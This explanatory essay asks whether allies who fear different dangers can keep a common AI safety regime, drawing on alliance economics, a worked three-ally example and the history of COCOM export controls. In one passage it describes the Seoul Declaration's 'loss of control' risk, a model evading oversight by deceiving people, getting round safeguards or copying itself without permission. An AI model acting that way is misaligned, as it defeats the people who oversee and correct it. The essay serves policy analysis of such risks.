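# Can allies with divergent threat perceptions sustain a shared AI safety regime?

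## What a shared AI safety regime is, and how allies' fears differ

In a shared AI safety regime, several governments each hold their own AI developers to common standards, tests or reporting duties. The European Union legislates for its members, but other allied governments have so far mostly issued declarations and compared testing methods.

Allies seem well placed to found a firmer regime because they already share secrets and plan together for war, but they do not always have the same threat perceptions. A threat perception is a government's judgement of how likely and how harmful a danger is, whether the danger is a rival state or a technology. Disagreement over the Soviet danger strained COCOM, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Walt (1997), in *Why alliances endure or collapse*, lists changing threat perceptions among the common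 reasons that military alliances collapse.

### Basic terms

An ally, in the strict sense, is a state that has a written promise of military help from another. The Stimson Center's *Assessing American Alliances Interactive Map Guide & FAQ* (2026) uses roughly this test, counting a country as an American ally only if an agreement contains an explicit American defence commitment, as Canada's does. The states that cooperate on AI safety do not exactly match any alliance. Kenya and Singapore, for example, are not American allies by this test, but they belong with American allies to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of AI institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI or develop methods for testing it).

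Most scholars start from Krasner's *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982), which defines a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. *Theories of international regimes*, by Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, uses the example of the rules and habits that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A regime is more than a single deal because it outlasts the immediate bargain and makes later ones easier.

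Krasner's definition of a regime counts beliefs of fact among its principles. On a strict reading, allies who disagree about the facts of a danger lack a shared principle and so cannot have a regime, which would settle the question by definition. It is more useful to define a regime loosely, as a lasting set of shared rules, procedures and expectations among governments, with or without a treaty. Whether such rules can survive a disagreement about facts is then an empirical question.

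A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time, such as the newest flagship of OpenAI or Google. Both companies were among the sixteen that accepted voluntary commitments in May 2024. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), defines frontier AI by comparison with "the most advanced models", so a model can leave the category without changing if competitors surpass it.

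An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. An evaluator might give a model graduate-level science questions and have a second model mark the answers. A safety standard is a rule about how developers must build, test or release their models. The Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) cites one from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers' evaluations to be reproducible and to produce results that hold outside the test setting.

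Under export controls, a government lists sensitive items, and a firm needs a licence to sell them abroad. The EU's list includes lasers and certain computers, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal portal. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2021), gives the software in self-driving cars as an everyday example.

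A control becomes extraterritorial when a government applies it to foreign firms or foreign-made goods, usually because the goods contain or depend on technology from that government's country. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Direct Product Rules*, a machine built in Asia with American components may fall under American export law.

### Two disagreements

When allies disagree over technology policy, they tend to mix two separate questions. One is how dangerous a rival state is, such as China now or the Soviet Union in the past. The other is what could go wrong with the technology, whoever builds it.

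Allies can study the same intelligence and still judge a rival differently. *Alliances* (Duffield 2012) presents the leading explanation, Walt's balance-of-threat theory, which holds that states judge a threat by a rival's overall power, proximity, offensive forces and aggressive intentions. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States on many measures, but it was near Western Europe and Japan and kept a huge army, so those states sided with the United States. Distance alone should lead Japan and the Netherlands to see China differently. Intentions are harder to judge because no one can observe them directly, and Duffield suggests that a government's reading of them may depend as much on the political systems involved as on any military balance.

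Arguments about AI involve at least three fears. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two of them in a statement they signed in Seoul in May 2024, published in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). One is misuse, in which a model could meaningfully help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is loss of human control, in which a model evades oversight by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

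The remaining fear is dependence on foreign suppliers, which differs in kind from the others because the danger may come from an ally. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the American government promotes exports of the whole American "AI stack", while some partner countries want to reduce their reliance on it, for example by steering government contracts to local firms. As of early 2026 the Council judged such decoupling "more a risk than a reality". The fear has some basis, because extraterritorial controls subject countries that use American technology to American rules about it.

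Agreement on one question does not bring agreement on the other. Picture two allies, and take China as the rival:

| | They agree about the technology | They differ about the technology |
|---|---|---|
| They agree about the rival | Both want to keep advanced chips from China, and both fear that a model could help terrorists to make a biological weapon. | Both want to keep advanced chips from China, but only one thinks loss of control likely enough to justify tests before release. |
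| They differ about the rival | Only one sees China as a military danger, but both want developers to test every frontier model for help with biological weapons. | One fears China above all; the other worries most about its reliance on American suppliers. |

These pairs are invented, but the Seoul signatories come close to the bottom-left cell. India, Indonesia, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United States all signed a text naming the same two severe risks, though they don't share a view of China. Even rivals can agree about the technology, according to the title of a Geneva Centre for Security Policy commentary, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

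However, a government's signature is weak evidence of what it fears, and governments change their minds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest official survey of AI dangers. Britain, the EU and China backed it and the United States declined to, according to Equitable Futures' newsletter commentary *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). If that is right, the United States moved some way from its partners in under two years. But it may have disliked the forum more than it doubted the danger.

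The two arguments are logically separate, but they affect each other. A government that thinks it is racing China has a reason to see safety tests as a handicap, and may come to see the dangers as smaller than it otherwise would.

### Denial and safety

COCOM was a denial regime, in which members agreed not to sell certain goods or knowledge to a rival. Such a regime is meant to hold back the rival, but it directly restrains the members' own exporters, who lose sales and take on paperwork. Under the EU rules, for instance, a firm must tell the authorities who will use the item and for what, and keep detailed records for five years. Every member that fears the rival benefits from slowing it, including members that had nothing to sell. A member that does not fear the rival bears its share of the burden and gets very little back.

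Members of a safety regime restrain their own developers, regardless of where those developers' customers are. The few countries with frontier developers bear most of the burden, which includes testing, delay and, at the extreme, never releasing a model. Many more countries benefit. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) points out that accidents and misuse cross borders, so a state will feel the effects of models that other states failed to regulate. By the same reasoning, the regime also benefits a rival's citizens. Developers may also benefit, because a single set of rules is cheaper to follow than ten inconsistent ones.

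Disagreement about the rival therefore damages a denial regime directly, but a safety regime only indirectly, through the worry about losing a race. The reverse is true of disagreement about the technology. This fits how Ho and colleagues sort international functions. They link common safety standards to safe development and harmonised regulation, and they link controls on inputs such as chips more firmly to geopolitical risk.

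Allies cannot count on their alliance alone to sustain a safety regime. Duffield stresses that alliances are directed at states outside their membership, and contrasts them with arms control, in which the participants seek security from each other. A safety regime looks more like arms control in this respect. A common enemy gives allies a habit of working together, but it does not by itself give them a reason to slow down their own companies.

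Denial and safety sometimes overlap. For example, the 2024 company commitments include strong security for unreleased model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. That security protects the public from thieves and also keeps rivals from getting the model.

### A ladder of commitment

Governments can commit to a shared safety regime to very different degrees. The lightest commitment is to exchange information. In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU stated their intent to share, where appropriate, what they learn about models' capabilities, limits and risks. Even this exchange can't be complete, because some findings are dangerous in themselves. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a post in which Canada's institute favours openness about an evaluation's purpose and method but would withhold sensitive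 test data on chemical and biological hazards.

Common test methods require more of governments, which must agree on how to choose the questions, put them to a model and score the replies, so that results from Seoul and London are comparable. The Network's July 2026 guidance is a step toward such methods, but it expressly leaves out the interpretation of results, so two governments could follow it exactly, get the same score and still disagree about whether the score is alarming.

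Mutual recognition goes further, in that one government accepts another's tests or certificates as if they were its own. If Japan recognised British tests, a developer that had passed them would not have to repeat them in Japan. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes mutual recognition for AI rules and lists weak consensus on risk perception among the obstacles to global governance. Japan would need to trust both the British testers' skill and their judgment about what to test for.

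With common release thresholds, allies agree on a level of danger at which no developer may release a model without further safeguards. Differences in threat perception are very hard to avoid here, because the allies have to agree on how much risk is too much. The UK government announced after the Seoul summit that 27 nations would work on shared thresholds for severe risks, though the nations promised only to develop proposals. The companies agreed to set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

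Joint enforcement is the most demanding commitment, and it is rare even for weapons. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but cannot punish anyone. It reports violations to the UN Security Council, which decides whether to impose sanctions. An AI equivalent would need inspectors whom every ally lets into its developers' premises, and an agreed penalty for companies or governments that break the rules.

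The GCSP commentary argues that states normally begin with narrow, practical steps and expand from there, as they did in civil aviation and nuclear safety. That is plausible, but people remember the successes, and plenty of other arrangements presumably began narrow and stayed narrow.

### What it means to sustain a regime

To sustain a regime, its members have to stay in it, comply with it and keep its rules up to date. A member can do one of these without the others. The Soviet Union belonged to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections, but secretly developed biological weapons. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors exposed the programme, rather than the treaty's own procedures. Conversely, in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, but both countries said they would still respect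 the numerical limits. Without inspections, neither could easily check the other's compliance.

Updating matters more for AI than for most subjects because the tests become obsolete. Once every leading model scores near the top of an evaluation, the evaluation no longer distinguishes between them, and a standard that relies on it no longer requires anything. Under Krasner's distinction, a regime survives if members change its rules and procedures but keep the underlying norms; if they abandon the norms, they have either a different regime or none. Hasenclever and colleagues warn that institutions lack resilience if they change whenever the strongest member finds them inconvenient, even if everyone obeys the latest version.

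Duffield's figures for military alliances offer a rough yardstick for how long a regime should last to count as sustained. Defensive alliances in existence between 1815 and 2003 lasted 13.4 years on average, and the true figure is higher because some were still in force when the count stopped. A regime also has to be resilient, and resilience, as Hasenclever and colleagues define it, shows only when the regime's surroundings change, such as when a leading member gets a new government or the technology suddenly becomes more capable. The Network dates from November 2024, so its record is still short on both longevity and resilience.

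## Theory: when governments that fear different things will still cooperate

Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied the more general problem of when governments will contribute to something that benefits all of them but that some want far more than others do. They mostly studied armies, tariffs and sanctions, but their answers are also relevant to AI safety rules, whose burdens and benefits are just as unevenly spread.

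### Who pays for a common good

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, treated an alliance's defence as a collective good, which benefits every member once it exists, even those that didn't pay for it. Once NATO was defending France and Germany, for example, defending Belgium cost almost nothing extra.

In their model, each government buys defence until another unit is worth only what it costs. Ally i therefore stops at vᵢ = c, where vᵢ is the value of another unit to ally i and c is its cost. The best amount for the alliance as a whole is larger, at v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ = c. No government counts the benefit to the others, so the alliance ends up with too little defence.

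The cost also falls unevenly. If a large ally buys all the defence it wants for itself, a small ally may already have more than it would have bought alone, and so spend nothing. Olson and Zeckhauser found a rank correlation of 0.49 between the national incomes of fourteen NATO members in 1964 and the share of income each spent on defence. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, the second-smallest economy of the fourteen, spent 7.7%, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola.

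The same reasoning applies to threat perception. If two allies are equally rich but one worries more about the common enemy, that ally pays a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits. On this theory, an alliance can survive when its members' fears differ, but the most worried member pays much of the cost and total spending stays too low.

Olson and Zeckhauser even thought distrust among allies might do some good, because governments that suspect one another keep larger forces, which also deter the common enemy. Later economists built such private benefits into "joint product" models, which *The Economic Theory of Alliances* (Sandler 1993) surveys. Similarly, a government might pay for its own AI testing institute because it does not want to rely on American companies' assurances, and other allies could still use the results.

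### When the least willing member sets the level

Olson and Zeckhauser assumed that contributions add up, so that one ally can make up for another. Some goods do not work like that. A dyke that several farmers maintain lets the sea in at its lowest point, however high the rest is. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his 1983 paper, Hirshleifer (1985) analyses this "weakest-link" case, in which everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ). With two parties, neither gains by contributing more than the other, so each matches the other up to the most it would want to give, and the level settles at the less willing party's limit.

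With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. If one government's researchers find a reliable way to detect a dangerous capability and publish it, every other government can use it.

Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had subjects contribute in sequence under each kind of rule. As theory predicts, free riding, or leaving others to provide a good one wants, was least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Free riding on a weakest-link good also harms the free rider, as when a farmer who neglects his stretch of dyke floods his own field.

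Weakest-link goods discourage free riding, but they make sincere disagreement between allies very damaging. A farmer who expects no flood has little reason to build a flood wall, and his neighbours cannot protect themselves by building theirs higher.

Parts of an AI safety regime seem to be different kinds of public goods. Test methods are close to best-shot goods, because one institute can develop a method for all. Release thresholds for open-weight models, which anyone can download, are closer to weakest-link goods, because a terrorist can use a model from whichever country has the laxest rule. Allies with different fears should therefore find it easier to share methods than to agree on thresholds.

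### An illustration: three allies and a strict rule

Suppose three hypothetical allies, A, B and C, each face a possible loss of 100. A puts the chance of that loss at 10%, B at 5% and C at 1%. A strict rule would cost each ally 2. It would halve the risk, but only if all three adopt it, which makes it a weakest-link good.

C expects to lose 100 × 1% = 1 without the rule and 0.5 with it. The rule's benefit to C is therefore 0.5, but its cost to C is 2, so C refuses, and A and B get nothing either. Yet by the allies' own estimates, the rule is worth 8 in total and costs 6.

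| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without a rule | 10 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| Benefit of the strict rule | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Net gain from the strict rule | 3 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 2 |
| Net gain from a light rule | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Net gain from the strict rule if A pays C 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 |

A and B can respond by diluting the rule, compensating C, coercing it, or sharing evidence that changes its estimate.

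### Dilution

Suppose the allies instead adopt a light rule that cuts the risk by 12% and costs each of them 0.1. C gains 0.02 and signs. The total gain falls only from 2 to 1.62, but 88% of the risk remains, compared with 50% under the strict rule. A gives up most of what it wanted. B gains 0.5 under either rule, so A can't count on B to hold out for the strict one.

Compliance with the light rule would be excellent. C would have no reason to cheat even if nobody were watching, because cheating would save it 0.1 but lose it 0.12 of protection.

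Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, warn against reading much into a record of high compliance. They were answering a "managerial" school of scholars, who had found that states generally keep their agreements without the threat of punishment. The managerialists blamed most lapses on vague texts, weak administrations or changed circumstances, and recommended consultation, technical help and transparency. Downs and colleagues accepted that compliance was high, but compared it with a school orchestra that, after its rehearsals are cut, makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier music.

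They measure difficulty by depth, which is how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two states that each charge tariffs of 100% and value the next period's gains at 95% of today's. A treaty to cut tariffs by 5% holds if a state that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. But even the threat of permanent retaliation can't support a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefit of the treaty.

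Real treaties fit this only partly. Downs and colleagues cite research which concluded that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting gases mostly recorded cuts that polluters were already willing to make. But the START treaty cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40% without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the treaty may have changed less than it seems. That may be right, but it is hard to test, because measuring a treaty's depth requires guessing what would have happened without it.

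The warning applies to AI. If allies adopted a code that every frontier developer already followed, they could report perfect compliance while adding very little safety. Weaker rules can still be useful if governments get better enforcement in return. *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) reports that American officials in 1954 tacitly accepted shorter COCOM lists in exchange for better enforcement.

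### Compensation

A payment of just over 1.5 would cover C's loss and persuade it to accept the strict rule. A can easily afford this because it gains 3. If the light rule is the fallback, A would pay up to 1.9 to avoid it, and C can hold out for close to that amount. Olson and Zeckhauser thought this kind of bargaining favours the ally with less at stake, because the keener ally loses more if talks fail, which makes its threat to walk away hard to believe.

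They also describe a more general solution, which is to share the cost of each additional unit in the same proportions as its benefit. If the whole bill of 6 were split this way, A would pay 3.75, B 1.875 and C 0.375. Every ally would then gain more from the strict rule than from the light one.

Governments can offer allies things other than money in return for cooperation. Olson and Zeckhauser note that some allies might contribute more in return for influence over policy, while others might give up influence to get their partners to contribute more. In an AI regime, a country with leading developers might offer a reluctant ally computing power, training for its testers or early access to models.

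### Coercion

C might also sign under pressure and then cheat. Cheating saves it 2, but the rule then fails and C loses its benefit of 0.5, so C gains 1.5 on net. A penalty of 3 deters C only if the chance of detection exceeds 1.5/3, or 50%. If the rule worked even without C, C would keep its 0.5 and gain the full 2 from cheating, so the chance of detection would have to exceed two-thirds.

Detecting violations depends partly on how the allies write the rule. Downs and colleagues describe an international limit on the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea. For more than two decades, ships discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, which an inspector can see. Port authorities could detain ships that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost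 perfect. By analogy, a rule that developers must file test results before release would be easier to enforce than one about how carefully they train their models.

A penalty for cheating gives C no reason to sign. Refusal is public, so it can be punished with certainty, and a penalty of a little over 1.5 would be enough to make C sign. But punishing an ally usually hurts the punisher too, through lost trade or goodwill. B gains only 0.5 from the strict rule and would not accept a larger loss to enforce it, so A would have to impose the penalty.

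C then has to believe that A will go through with it. In *Coercive cooperation*, Martin (1992) studied 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945, and looked in detail at several cases, including the American-led embargo on a Soviet pipeline. She concludes that other governments join a sanctions effort when the leading state's commitment is credible, and that credibility rests mainly on international institutions and on that state's willingness to bear heavy costs itself. If her finding carries over to safety rules, A should bind its own developers before pressing C. However, sanctions are aimed at a target, and a safety regime has no target in that sense.

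Farrell and Newman (2019) explain where the power to punish may come from. Banks, internet firms and manufacturers tend to route their business through a few central hubs because it is efficient. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the panopticon effect) or cut others off from it (the chokepoint effect). Farrell and Newman call the use of such a position weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its place in a network for bargaining advantage. In the three-ally example, the panopticon effect raises the chance of detection and the chokepoint effect supplies the penalty.

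Whether one ally can act alone depends on where the hubs are and on its own laws. SWIFT, the messaging service that some 11,000 financial institutions use to arrange payments, has its headquarters in Belgium, so the United States needed European agreement to cut anyone off. Much of the world's internet traffic passes through the United States, so the American government could monitor it over its allies' objections, but it had no authority under domestic law to make internet companies shut other states out.

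Coercion also leaves C worse off than it was without any rule, so C has a lasting reason to escape, whereas an ally that receives a fair payment has a reason to stay. Farrell and Newman expect states to look for alternatives to a hub if its owner abuses it. They think a rapid break is most likely if America's own allies lose patience, since West European states control some hubs and could credibly build others. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, are even more sceptical. They argue that a dominant state is tempted to extend its controls further than a chokepoint requires, and that its partners then enforce them half-heartedly. Even under COCOM, the Japanese firm Toshiba and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold banned milling machines to the Soviet Union.

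### Shared evidence

The strict rule is worth 50 times C's estimate of the risk, so C will accept it without payment or penalty once its estimate rises above 4%. Joint tests of AI models could provide evidence that raises the estimate. Changing C's estimate is the cheapest remedy if it works. Downs and colleagues emphasize punishment, but they concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They add that nobody knows much about how to cause such changes deliberately.

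Evidence can also reduce fear. If tests lowered B's estimate from 5% to 3%, B would refuse the strict rule too. An institute that published only alarming results would soon lose its power to persuade, so allies who rely on this remedy have to accept that it may lead to a lighter rule.

Governments do not always have to agree on the odds in advance. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, notes that actors who disagree about probabilities can still disclose what they would do if a given warning appeared. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file such if-then plans. In the example, C could promise to adopt the strict rule if a model passed an agreed danger threshold in a test. C thinks this unlikely, so the promise seems to demand little of it, while A thinks it fairly likely and so sees the promise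 as valuable. Their disagreement therefore makes the deal easier. The arrangement is useless, though, if the harm comes without a warning or if C disputes the test result.

Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which players had to invest jointly to avert a catastrophe. When they did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, or how bad the consequences would be, cooperation collapsed, even among players who understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. This problem does not arise in the strict rule example because all three allies know exactly how much protection the rule gives. In practice, A and B might fail to agree with each other if nobody knew how strict a rule had to be.

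### Changing the assumptions

In the example, all three allies have the same possible loss, but C would join even at its present estimate of 1% if it stood to lose more than 400. A country may also have a low estimate because it is less exposed. If C's power stations run on old equipment with no internet connection, for instance, it may really be safer from AI-assisted hacking than A. Better evidence would then confirm C's view, so compensating C would make more sense than trying to persuade it.

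If all three face the same risk and disagree only about its size, they can't all be right, and the worried majority may be wrong. The total gain of 2 is then a sum of incompatible beliefs. If the true chance is 10% for each, the strict rule would bring the allies a net gain of 9, and C's refusal would deprive them of it. If it is 1%, the rule would cost 6 for a benefit of 1.5, and C's refusal would spare them a net loss of 4.5.

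The example also assumes that governments state their fears honestly. Olson and Zeckhauser make the same assumption in a footnote, but compensation gives allies a reason to understate their fears. Suppose B sees C being paid and claims to put the risk at 3%. B can now ask for a little over 0.5, on top of C's 1.5. That would leave A with slightly less than 1, so this one false claim would be enough to make A prefer the light rule to the strict one. The same problem arises when governments have private information about their costs. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyse weakest-link goods when each participant alone knows what contributing would cost it, and find that even the best stable outcome is inefficient.

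The need for full participation matters most. If A and B could cut the risk by more than 40% on their own, each would gain by going ahead without C, which would be protected without contributing. This could be realistic if nearly all frontier developers were in A and B. Downs and colleagues suggest that many deep regimes have few members for a similar reason, because leaving out reluctant states lets the rest set a higher standard. Hirshleifer's formula allows for cases in between, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others also count. But if one ally could provide all the protection alone at a cost of 6, even A would refuse, because it would gain only 5, though the three together would gain 8.

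We cannot tell from theory which of these cases real allies are in. A government that rejects a strict rule may think the danger is remote, fear the danger but find the rule too expensive for its developers, or be holding out for a better offer. All three governments would vote the same way, but a remedy that works for one could fail with another. For example, compensation would win over the second government, while new evidence of danger would only confirm what it already believes.

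## The historical record of COCOM, 1949 to 1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) lasted just over 44 years, and no member left while the Soviet Union existed, though members often disagreed about how dangerous the Soviet Union and China were. The disagreement did weaken COCOM, as members shortened the lists of controlled goods, approved more and more exceptions and sometimes failed to stop their own firms from cheating.

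### How the committee worked

The United States, Britain and France planned COCOM after the Second World War and recruited other governments in secret. The founders completed the framework in November 1949 and the committee began work on 1 January 1950, so some histories date its start to 1949 and others to 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a report by the US Congress's research agency, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes the system.

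OTA doubted that COCOM's founders had put their understanding in writing. They probably made a gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously. No member had a legal duty to attend meetings or obey decisions. The governments kept the committee's work confidential, and German officials told OTA that COCOM would probably collapse if national parliaments had to ratify it.

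COCOM kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials, and dual-use industrial goods such as jet engines and computers. Members argued mostly about the industrial list. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive goods on it to communist countries, to limit the quantity of some others, and to monitor how buyers used the rest. They reviewed the lists every few years, and any member could propose additions and deletions.

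A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item needed an exception. Its government sent the request to Paris, where representatives of all the members met weekly. They had 18 days to decide, and another two weeks if they missed the deadline. Under the consensus rule, one objection blocked the sale. A government could still go ahead by declaring a national interest, but members did this only about a dozen times in thirty years. More often, a government that expected an objection did not submit the case to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

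Under the consensus rule, the least worried member could keep an item off the list, but once an item was listed, the most worried member could stop anyone from selling it or removing it from the list. This may be one reason the list's length changed so little after the early 1960s.

COCOM had no power to punish anyone. Each government licensed and prosecuted its own firms under its own laws. The United States also claimed control over American goods after they were sold abroad, so a French firm needed an American licence to resell an American machine to Poland.

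Seven countries started COCOM: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989, which brought the total to seventeen, according to Lind and Mastanduno. Sweden and Switzerland made some of the same goods but wanted to stay neutral, so they cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

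### The first lists

The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952. In between, the Korean War made West Europeans more afraid of a Soviet attack and more willing to restrict trade. By August 1954, a year after the fighting stopped, members had cut the list to 170.

The United States also had great economic power over its allies in COCOM's early years. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with the East. Under the Battle Act of 1951, it could stop aid to any country that sold restricted goods to the communist bloc. It never did, partly because presidents could treat a COCOM exception as grounds for letting the aid continue. By 1955 Western Europe's trade with the East was worth more than the aid.

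*Trade as a strategic weapon* reports that in 1950 some officials in the US commerce and defence departments suggested coercing reluctant allies, but the State Department opposed this and its view prevailed.

The same article notes that Norway, Denmark and Belgium were especially wary of economic warfare. Germany had overrun all three a few years earlier, and they were directly exposed to a Soviet attack. Presumably they were wary because they feared provoking the Soviet Union, not because they thought it harmless. A vote against strict controls is therefore poor evidence that a government feels safe.

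### Britain's break over China

During the Korean War the allies set up a second committee to run an embargo on China that was stricter than the one on the Soviet Union. The extra restrictions became known as the China differential. In January 1956 Britain told the United States that it wanted to eliminate the whole differential within a year, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*.

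The United States blocked every attempt to revise the China controls, so its partners made more use of exceptions. Kalijarvi told the Secretary of State in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that requests to ship embargoed goods to China had risen from $3 million in 1954 to $10 million in 1955 and more than $79 million in 1956. In January 1957 the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that not all the allies shared Britain's views but that the exceptions procedure "gives us some latitude" (Hansard, 1957).

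That April the Americans offered to ease the controls on China but asked for tighter ones on the Soviet bloc in Europe. The allies negotiated for three weeks in May without agreeing. On 30 May Lloyd announced that Britain would use the same lists for China as for the Soviet bloc, though he also promised to keep cooperating with the allies on controls for both (Hansard, 1957). The differential ended that year.

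Britain broke a common rule in public, but it stayed in COCOM and suffered no obvious penalty. It helped that President Eisenhower partly agreed with Britain. An editors' note to the *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower* records that on 5 June Eisenhower admitted he saw little advantage in keeping the differential. When Britain pressed for an extensive revision of COCOM's own lists, he told the National Security Council that his views on the futility of many trade controls were already well known. Eisenhower and his own officials may have differed in their perceptions of the threat as much as Washington and London did.

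A second China differential followed in 1969, making 42 items harder to license for China than for the Soviet Union in order to hinder Chinese nuclear tests. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) uses archives from Japan, the United States, China, Britain and France to show how COCOM's members dismantled it. Even before 1969, American delegates had argued that none of the computers on COCOM's list should go to China, because they could improve the yield of warheads and the accuracy of missiles. Japan replied that it could not accept stricter controls. Britain, which was paying for about half of its industry's research on advanced computers, wanted looser ones.

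By March 1975 members had removed 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers. Although their firms were competing for Chinese orders, the governments worked together to relax the rules that held all of them back. In 1972 one Japanese company proposed that the prime minister take computers to Beijing as souvenirs, but COCOM did not approve. Gong argues that members gradually formed a shared view of the risk from China and of the safeguards they needed. President Nixon was also seeking better relations with Beijing, and the State Department wanted American firms to be able to compete with Japanese and European ones. Fear of China weakened as commercial pressure to relax the controls grew, so it is hard to say which change mattered more.

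### A narrower list, then détente

Lind and Mastanduno judge that COCOM worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when the United States mostly deferred to its partners' wish for a short list of goods with real military importance. The list had 161 items in August 1965.

The United States did not always defer to its allies. In 1962 it tried to stop them from selling wide steel pipe for a Soviet oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It took the proposal to NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in COCOM. West Germany gave in and made its firms cancel signed contracts, but Britain, Italy and Japan sold similar pipe anyway. According to OTA, the embargo delayed the pipeline by only a year and led the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe-making. Many Europeans suspected that American oil companies were behind the embargo because the companies feared cheap Soviet oil.

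In the 1970s the superpowers pursued détente, a policy of easing tensions through talks and trade. The value of COCOM's approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977. Lind and Mastanduno write that exceptions reached thousands a year. The figures that OTA collected are somewhat lower:

| Year | Exception requests | Of which American | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 12 |
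| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 31 |

Members refused no more than 4% of requests in any of these years, though this may make COCOM look laxer than it was, because governments may not have submitted requests they expected to lose. The United States was the strictest member and raised objections in 30 of the 31 cases that COCOM refused in 1977, but it also asked for far more exceptions than would be expected of one member in a committee of fifteen. Its firms led the world in computers, which made up about 60% of the value of approved exceptions. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped improve Soviet missile guidance.

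### What the allies said in 1979

OTA interviewed officials and businesspeople in West Germany, France and Japan. It did not attempt a representative sample, but it found the answers fairly uniform. All three governments wanted to keep weapons from the Soviet Union and would have done so even without COCOM. Their complaints were about dual-use goods and the United States.

West German officials called COCOM necessary. Some thought that without it, the Japanese would be less careful about exports to Eastern Europe, which was too far from Japan to threaten it. But the Germans found American licensing slow and unpredictable. They cited President Carter's 1978 decision to block an American firm's sale of a computer to the Soviet Union, which he reversed nine months later. Some saw uncertain American leadership as a greater danger than the sale of technology.

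French officials were more critical. Some called COCOM a relic of the Cold War, and most wanted general guidelines instead of case-by-case decisions. One said this would let France judge for itself how to protect itself from the Russians. Another still valued COCOM for slowing technology transfer.

Japan had its own reasons to fear the Soviet Union, with which it had no peace treaty and still had a dispute over islands. COCOM also gave Japan a convenient excuse to refuse Soviet or Chinese requests for goods with obvious military uses. But Japan had little or no sympathy for stricter controls.

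American officials thought that COCOM worked surprisingly well for such an informal body. American executives complained that foreign competitors were evading the rules, but had little evidence beyond anecdotes. The Europeans suspected the United States of holding up their sales to help American firms. These suspicions did harm even when they were unfounded, because a government that thinks its ally is protecting a market has little reason to trust that ally's security warnings.

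### The Siberian pipeline

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, American officials wanted export controls to weaken the Soviet economy as a whole, and they pressed their partners to restrict even ordinary personal computers. They also wanted to control manufacturing know-how, but several European governments had already said they lacked the legal power to do so.

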